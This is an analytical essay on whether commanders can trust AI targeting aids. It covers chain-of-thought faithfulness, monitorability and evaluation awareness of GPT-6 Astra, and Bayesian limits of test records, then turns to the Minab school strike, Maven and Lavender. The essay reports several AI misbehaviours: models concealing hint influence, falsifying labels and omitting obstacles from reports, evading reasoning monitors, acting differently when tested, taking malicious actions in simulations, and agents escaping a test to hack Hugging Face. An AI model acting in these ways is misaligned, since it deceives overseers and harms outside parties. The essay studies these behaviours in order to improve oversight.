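Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added cues such as an expert's supposed answer, and the models' answers shifted although their explanations never mentioned the cues. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers tested two reasoning models with six types of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed account isn't necessarily faithful.

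Young tested the same six types of hint on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, again including DeepSeek-R1. The models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that influenced their answers, and the rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. The exact figures are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

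Where the models acknowledged the hint may matter more to a headquarters. By a keyword count, they mentioned it in their working about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only about 28.6% of the time. A commander would probably see the final answer on her screen, but her staff could learn more from the working if the vendor lets them see it.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) gives an example of a hidden influence in which a model is asked to add 15 and 27, and the question includes a tag giving the answer as 40. The model writes "15 + 27 = 40" and doesn't mention the tag. In December 2025, 11 models were tested with hints that all pointed to wrong answers, and they mentioned the hints in 20.7% of trials. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

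The 20.7% is not comparable with Young's figures, because Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint and may have had no reason to mention it. When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes about 99% of the time. He takes this as a sign that they had seen the hints and left them out. But the hint was still in the conversation when he asked, so a model could have found it by rereading. In a further test, Mehta told models to look for hints and report them, and they did so on 68.2% of questions that had none. If a commander asks her aid whether an old note influenced it, the aid may therefore answer yes even if the note had no influence.

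Models in Mehta's tests were especially likely to follow hints about what the user believed, doing so 45.5% of the time. An officer who types "we think this is a munitions store, do you agree?" may get her own opinion back, with the lorries given as the reason. She would do better to ask what the building is and wait for the answer before sharing her own view.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention the cues that influenced them significantly more often than other models do, and suggests that training with rule-based rewards promotes this. However, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a later result in which training that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. How developers train a model probably matters more to its faithfulness than whether they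 call it a reasoning model.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An account can leave out one cause and still be right about the others. If the lorries and the note both contributed to the label, a paragraph that mentions only the lorries is incomplete but not false. That may be good enough for a researcher studying how models reason, but not for a commander if the missing cause would have made her doubt the label.

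### Reasoning that has become harder to monitor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought. Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write anything incriminating in its chain of thought. It could also do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning, which suggests that its answers may depend less on the reasoning it does write.

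OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that the findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need techniques beyond examining the chain of thought.

In mid-2025, before Astra's launch, several OpenAI staff co-wrote a paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight, according to Gizmodo. At the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared other companies would take Astra's design further, until people could no longer follow models' reasoning at all.

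A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was harder still to monitor in some tests. It was also more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to passages from OpenAI's system card quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A decision aid that did this could give a label with high confidence without mentioning that half the footage had failed to load. Under the Pentagon's 30-day rule for new models, such a change could reach a headquarters before anyone there knew about it.

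### What 1,000 correct cases prove

If stated reasons are doubtful, a commander might fall back on the aid's record. Suppose an aid has made no errors in 1,000 cases comparable to tonight's. Let its true error rate in such cases be *p*, and suppose that its errors are independent of one another. The chance of getting one case right is 1 − *p*, so the chance of getting all 1,000 right is (1 − *p*)^1000. To find the highest error rate that fits this record reasonably well, set that chance at 5%:

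(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If the true error rate were above 0.3%, a run of 1,000 cases without an error would happen less than one time in 20. Such a run therefore puts the upper bound on the error rate at 0.3%, with 95% confidence. By the rule of three, the bound after *n* cases without an error is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The commander's force might think there is a 2% chance that the aid is misaligned. That number is only an illustration, since nobody knows how to measure this chance well. The force can use Bayes' theorem to work out how much the record should change its estimate. For that it needs the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing this record if the aid is misaligned, divided by the chance of seeing it if the aid is not.

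Call the chance of a perfect record from an aid that isn't misaligned *L*. If a misaligned aid would behave identically in those 1,000 cases, its chance of a perfect record is also *L*, and the likelihood ratio is *L*/*L* = 1. The probability that the aid is misaligned, given the record, is then:

(0.02 × *L*) / (0.02 × *L* + 0.98 × *L*) = 0.02

*L* cancels, so the suspicion stays at 2%. It would still be 2% after a million perfect cases, because more cases change *L* but not the ratio.

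This result depends on the two aids behaving identically. If a misaligned aid would occasionally make a mistake that the other wouldn't, a perfect record is evidence against misalignment.

| Extra mistakes a misaligned aid would make in such cases | Likelihood ratio of a perfect record | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.90 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.7% |
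| 1 in 100 | 0.00004 | About one in a million |

So a long record of good performance is good evidence that a system is not misaligned and clumsy, but it does little to rule out a misaligned system that rarely or never errs where people are looking.

How much a 2% suspicion of misalignment adds to the commander's risk tonight depends on how often a misaligned aid would mislead her. If it would certainly mislead her tonight, the suspicion adds up to two percentage points, several times more than the 0.3 points that ordinary error could plausibly add. If it would mislead her about only one building in 100, the suspicion adds 0.02 points. But her own aid has been wrong in 12 of 40 cases near towns, so ordinary error is a much greater danger for the warehouse than misalignment. Misalignment matters most for aids with excellent records, because people have stopped checking them.

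### Why behaviour might differ when nobody checks

An aid can be misaligned without plotting anything. Suppose the vendor trained it on commanders' approvals, and it learned to produce nominations they approve. In the test set, troops had searched every building, and the commanders had approved the nominations that turned out to be right. An aid that selects what commanders will approve would therefore score as well as one that selects what is correct. In a town that nobody will search for months, the first aid might nominate whatever looks most convincing on a screen.

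A saboteur could also produce this pattern. Someone who tampered with the training images might teach a classifier to work normally unless a particular mark appears on a roof. If no test image contains the mark, the tests can't distinguish the tampered classifier from a sound one.

A more capable system might tell tests apart from real use. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, spent three days evaluating a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. At one high setting for reasoning effort, the model's reasoning expressed awareness that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for an earlier model, GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, the figure for GPT-6 Astra was 50.6%. Partly for this reason, Apollo told OpenAI that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

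Tests still provide some evidence if a system recognises only some of them. Suppose a misaligned aid recognises half of the 1,000 cases and behaves perfectly in those, but makes one extra mistake per 1,000 cases in the rest. A perfect record would then reduce the suspicion of misalignment from 2% to about 1.2%, instead of the 0.7% in the table. But Apollo's figures may understate how often Astra recognised a test, because they count only recognition that the model put into words.

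OpenAI found fewer signs that Astra recognised a test when the tests were more realistic. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and simulated how Astra would have continued them. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra also received 34 flags for seriously misaligned behaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown signs of recognising a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This is some evidence that Astra behaves better even when it doesn't recognise a test. However, six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

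Whether a military decision aid could detect a test depends partly on the type of software. A classifier that only labels images has no obvious way to do so, unless someone has tampered with it. A language model that reads a whole case file might detect a test from a map that shows last year's front line. Testers can make this harder by changing all the dates in old cases and mixing them into the live queue in the same format.

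### Misbehaviour in tests and outside them

One of Apollo's tests resembles the work of a decision aid. In a simulated research task that involved labelling data, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and it sometimes repeated false claims when a human asked follow-up questions. GPT-5.6 Sol had falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. Astra falsified none in 20,000 further runs where the instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would do.

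Sol's behaviour would show up in almost any test. Astra's is harder to find. If a force ran only 1,000 test cases on a system that falsified 17 labels in 10,000, the system would have a perfect record nearly one time in five, even if it could not detect the test.

Models also sometimes do things their users haven't authorised. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), the model took malicious actions against simulated parties outside the task. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports a higher figure from AISI's tests, 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The two figures for Astra probably come from different versions of the test.

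No real systems were at risk in these simulations, and Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation. AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced its behaviour. If Astra attacks outsiders only when it has correctly worked out that they aren't real, the results are weaker evidence of how it would behave in actual use.

In one well-known case outside a simulation, Bensinger reports, OpenAI's agents broke out of a secure test in July 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented this, and says it has since added stronger ones.

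These agents had tools and hard technical problems to solve. A decision aid that only displays information has less opportunity to exceed its authority. But the Pentagon's plans include agents that scan intelligence systems and generate options for commanders, and an agent that can search a network can also search parts that nobody meant it to access. AISI's results suggest one easy precaution, which is to state the task's limits instead of leaving the system to infer them.

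### Evidence that could tell the difference

Nobody has publicly shown that a deployed military decision aid deceived its commander in the way these arguments describe, which is a fair reason not to treat every nomination as a possible trick. But the absence of public cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because a successful deception would look like a correct label or an honest mistake, and armed forces classify most of what they learn about their failures.

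Human advisers can deceive too, as Curveball did, and armies still use them. But armies don't rely only on a human source's record. They also ask who he is, what he wants, who else he talks to and whether anyone can confirm his story. The comparison with people therefore supports investigating AI aids in similar ways rather than trusting them on their record alone.

To reduce the 2% suspicion, a force needs evidence that would probably look different if the aid were misaligned. Suppose auditors use a method that detects a hidden aim 60% of the time when there is one and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there isn't. If the aid passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, and the suspicion falls from 2% to about 0.9%. If it fails, the suspicion rises to about 20%. Even one imperfect audit can therefore shift the suspicion in a way that a million perfect cases could not,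 provided that the auditors have estimated their method's detection and false alarm rates correctly. Those rates are hard to estimate because auditors have few known examples of hidden aims to practise on.

If the vendor's training records show that the aid was rewarded for approvals, the force has a specific reason to worry and knows which cases to test. Records of who could alter the training images can likewise give the force a reason to suspect sabotage and help it decide what to test.

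Outside testers can also help, since a rival has less reason to overlook a fault. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety and misalignment tests on the other's public models, and OpenAI published its findings that August. But these were tests of behaviour, so a model that detected them could distort the results. Methods that examine a model's internal activity might avoid this problem, and OpenAI's system card lists them among the alternatives to reading a chain of thought that the company is investigating.

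A headquarters can gather some evidence itself by checking live nominations at random. If the aid can't tell beforehand which nominations the staff will check, it can't behave well only on those. Suppose it has a perfect record in tests but misleads its users about one live nomination in 100. Staff who check 200 at random have about an 87% chance of finding at least one such error. One error wouldn't show that the aid was misaligned, since the enemy might have changed its methods or the camera might have failed. But a clear gap between the error rates in tests and in use would justify calling in the auditors.

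The checks have to use sources that the aid doesn't control. If staff check a label by asking the aid for more detail or watching clips it selected, a misaligned aid would influence the check too.

### Whether understanding would help the commander

Reading an aid's reasons would do little to protect a commander if the aid is misaligned. The reasons may not reflect how the aid reached its output even when nothing else is wrong, and an aid that had learned to win approval would probably give reasons that win approval. A prediction test wouldn't help much either. An officer might learn to predict an aid's outputs perfectly in 40 test cases, but what she learned wouldn't apply to situations where the aid behaves differently.

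Understanding the warehouse is more useful than understanding the decision aid, because the warehouse holds flour whatever the aid's aims are. If the commander watches all the footage, not just the clips beside the label, she may see sacks coming off a lorry. If her intelligence officer has an informant in the town, he can ask what the building is. Neither of them needs to know why the aid was wrong, and the same checks would catch an ordinary mistake.

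This protection is weaker if all her evidence comes through the aid. An aid can mislead her using only true statements, for example by showing the lorries that arrive after dark and omitting those that deliver bread in the morning. She could then follow the whole case, find it convincing, and be wrong. Access to evidence that the aid didn't select protects her, but with ten minutes to decide, she will have that access only if somebody arranged it beforehand.

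Some kinds of misalignment would not show up in any single case. Suppose the aid ranks six real military targets and leaves out a seventh, a rocket battery. The commander could fully understand each of the six, approve them for good reasons, and still not know about the battery. To notice the omission, someone would have to compare the aid's lists over several weeks with targets that scouts, informants and other units had found without it.

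## What is known of AI-assisted approvals in recent wars

Armed forces have used decision aids in several recent wars, but they have published almost nothing about what officers see, know and check before they approve a strike. The public evidence consists of official statements, testimony from named people, accounts from unnamed officials, and outsiders' inferences. Officials can say with authority who approved a strike, but they have an interest in defending it. Unnamed officials may know what happened inside a headquarters, but outsiders can't check their accounts. Without privileged access, Nadibaidze and colleagues found it difficult to identify what a decision aid contributed to any particular use of force.

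### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software. The best public description comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he said Maven combines radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also finds the unit best placed to strike a target and generates courses of action, including which munitions to use. An approver may therefore see a target, a unit and a weapon together. In his published remarks, Stanley doesn't say whether the approver also sees the underlying evidence or any error rates.

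The evidence about Claude, Anthropic's language model, is weaker. Unnamed sources told Lyngaas that AI tools such as Claude sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating and prioritising targets, according to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. No official account seems to specify which target nominations Claude influenced.

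Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "we follow the law and humans make decisions". Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), has also said humans have the final say on what to strike. This is probably true in the sense that a person approved each strike, and nobody has published evidence that Maven launched one by itself. But Hegseth's statement would also be true if an officer approved every nomination without reading it, so it doesn't show whether anyone did more than ratify the nominations.

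Some outsiders infer haste from the number of strikes. US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which an article in War on the Rocks converts into roughly 86 seconds per decision. That figure assumes one person approved all the targets in turn that day. Ten officers working in parallel would have had more than 14 minutes for each target, and staff had prepared many first-day targets before the war. More direct evidence about the staff's work comes from people familiar with the Pentagon's review, who told Bloomberg that preparing target lists could take hours in earlier conflicts but that Maven helped condense much of this into minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

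Little is public about Maven's errors. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. An approver who knew these figures would have some idea of when Maven is reliable. But the figures are old, and they cover recognising objects, not judging whether a building is a lawful target. It isn't publicly known whether Centcom's approvers had seen them or anything more recent.

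### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but an unnamed US official said in March that a preliminary assessment had found the US at fault (Michigan Public, 2026).

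Published death tolls for the Minab school strike conflict. The most detailed is from Minab's prosecutor, who in early April counted 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times). It had earlier reported nearly 200 dead, including an estimated 120 children, in *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

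Iran's figures differ too. Its UN ambassador said at least 175 people had died, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, but in November its UN mission put the number at 168 children and teachers, according to Tehran Times' *Iran urges world to remember children killed in Minab school strikes*. Iranian state media had earlier reported that 168 children had died, as Lyngaas notes. Since the detailed counts include about 120 children, state media probably mistook the total death toll for the number of children.

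Anyone who looked at recent images could have seen that the site had changed. By 2017, a wall and separate entrances divided the school from the compound, and a play area was visible on Google Earth, according to an analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school also had its own website.

People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that at least one US analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, in a tool with no link to the official targeting database. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years without updating the database, which dates from the 1980s. This closely resembles the hypothetical case of the yard that an old map marked as army property. A commander who saw only the database entry would have had little reason to doubt it.

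NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used satellite images that were seven years old and did not show the school. Such images would date from about 2019, but a commercial image from 2018 already showed a football pitch and painted walls. Either the officials' images were older than reported, or the school was visible and nobody recognised it. Showing the approver the date of the image would have helped in either case. If the school was visible, she could also have seen the mistake herself.

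Commanders had at least one more chance to check. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip this step for the opening day of a campaign. The Los Angeles Times reported that Centcom vetted targets before the war, so either the vetting didn't cover the school or it failed to correct the label.

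Commanders may also have been warned. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) cites a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence. Press TV is Iranian state media, but O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, also mentions ignored warnings, citing reports sourced to US officials. If these reports are right, the commanders had the information they needed to stop and check, so opacity was not the problem.

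In September a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. NDTV quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" the target. The finding is not binding, and the White House dismissed it.

### Whether AI contributed to the strike

People who blame AI for the Minab school strike may mean different things. The evidence is against the claim that AI mistook the school for a naval facility, because the database already contained the wrong label. In March, unnamed sources told Semafor that people had made the error (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, likewise holds the Pentagon responsible.

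Another possibility is that AI moved a mislabelled site up the list. Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that the site went into Maven with other potential targets and came out among those recommended for the first day. They didn't publicly explain how much the software contributed to that choice.

People may also have checked less because they were using AI. Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying its deficiencies, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts can be true. If so, the staff needed to know the simple fact that Maven would not check whether its data was current, not how its algorithms worked. After the strike, Palantir added a function that reviews the intelligence behind a target again, and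 one unnamed person says it has already found some anomalies.

Bloomberg's investigation is the strongest public evidence that AI played any role. Citing more than two dozen unnamed current and former officials, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators found over-reliance on AI to be one cause, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. But no published official finding establishes that AI contributed, and O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon still had not released its findings.

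Defense One (2026) infers from the strike that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it. Speed may have contributed, but analysts had also missed the error for years in peacetime. Staff cuts may have mattered as well. Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, according to NDTV, and no such specialist reviewed the site, though that review was not mandatory.

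### Short reviews in Gaza

The best-known account of very short reviews comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and Local Call. They described Lavender, which scores people as suspected militants, and Gospel, which recommends buildings as targets. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said a sample check had found Lavender right about 90% of the time.

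If this account is accurate, the approvers knew the system's overall error rate but used a check that could catch very few of its errors. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and five of those 100 are women. Checking only for sex would catch those five, or 5% of the errors, and would miss every male civilian whose phone use resembled a militant's.

The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definition and the military's own rules. This statement and the rule described earlier in *JUSTICE*, that commanders must begin with the underlying data, are official accounts of procedure, while the officers described practice. Units can ignore a strict rule, so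 the two accounts don't necessarily contradict each other. Outsiders would need logs from many units to find out how common 20-second reviews were, and Israel has not published them.

### Drones in Ukraine

The evidence from Ukraine is mostly about drones, whose operators often watch the target on live video. Unlike a commander reading a list, these operators can check the AI's label against the scene, at least while the picture is clear.

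*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian drone companies interviewed always leave the final strike decision to a human. One developer, Matviyuk, said that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. These are statements from named companies about the design of their own products. They don't show how often operators under fire overrule the software, or whether those operators know its error rates.

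### The September 2026 hearing

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in September that AI had shortened some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, according to Military Times. She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She did not present measurements of what operators knew.

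Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, argued that policymakers should consider how autonomous a system is, but also whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. He said that small changes in a statistical system's inputs can produce very different outputs, and that investigators may struggle to reconstruct how a complex one reached a recommendation.

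The Minab strike supports much of this argument. People still gave the approval when using Maven, so a rule limiting autonomy would not have prevented the strike, while asking how the system fails might have revealed that it didn't check for outdated data. But the reported error was an old database entry, which could mislead ordinary software just as easily, and a force that investigated only statistical failures would miss it. Autonomy still matters, because a human approver has a chance to notice a mistake.

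### The missing records

Suppose an aid nominates 1,000 targets, 40 of them wrongly, and a log shows that commanders approved 980 and rejected 20. The commanders caught half of the errors if all 20 rejected nominations were wrong, and none if all 20 were correct. The log would look the same either way, so nobody could tell from it whether the commanders understood anything about the aid or the targets.

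Famous cases can't show how often AI-assisted approvals are wrong, just as the case of Curveball, who fabricated claims about Iraqi weapons, can't show how often informants are wrong. A mistaken strike on an empty shed may attract no attention, and when an officer rightly rejects a target nomination, there is no strike for a journalist to investigate.

At the hearing, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked to what extent the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. In May, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had ended funding for a platform that managed civilian-harm data, which has made such checks harder.

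Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International proposed that the Pentagon disclose in its annual reports on civilian casualties whether AI was involved. That would help to count incidents but reveal little about what approvers understood, because the answer could be yes for almost any strike planned through Maven. Investigators would need more detailed records to learn that, some of which may already exist in classified form.

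| Record | What investigators could learn from it |
|---|---|
| A copy of the screen at the moment of approval | What the approver was shown, including warnings and image dates |
| Which files she and her staff opened, and when | Whether anyone looked at the evidence, and for how long |
| The error rates and limits she had received | What she could have known about the aid's weaknesses |
| Every rejection and query, with reasons | What made her doubt a nomination |
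| What the target turned out to be, for approved and rejected nominations | How many of the aid's errors she caught |
| The version of the software and the data it used | Whether the aid would give the same output again |

Militaries can already work out some of what informed a strike. After a mistaken US strike in Kabul in 2021, a review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed, according to War on the Rocks. Even complete logs, however, would show that an officer opened an image but not how she interpreted it. The Minab investigation was meant to include interviews with everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike. But people who know that a target was a school may misremember how sure they were before the strike. A military could get better evidence by asking a random sample of approvers why they approved a strike and what would have made them refuse,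 soon after the approval and before anyone knows the result.
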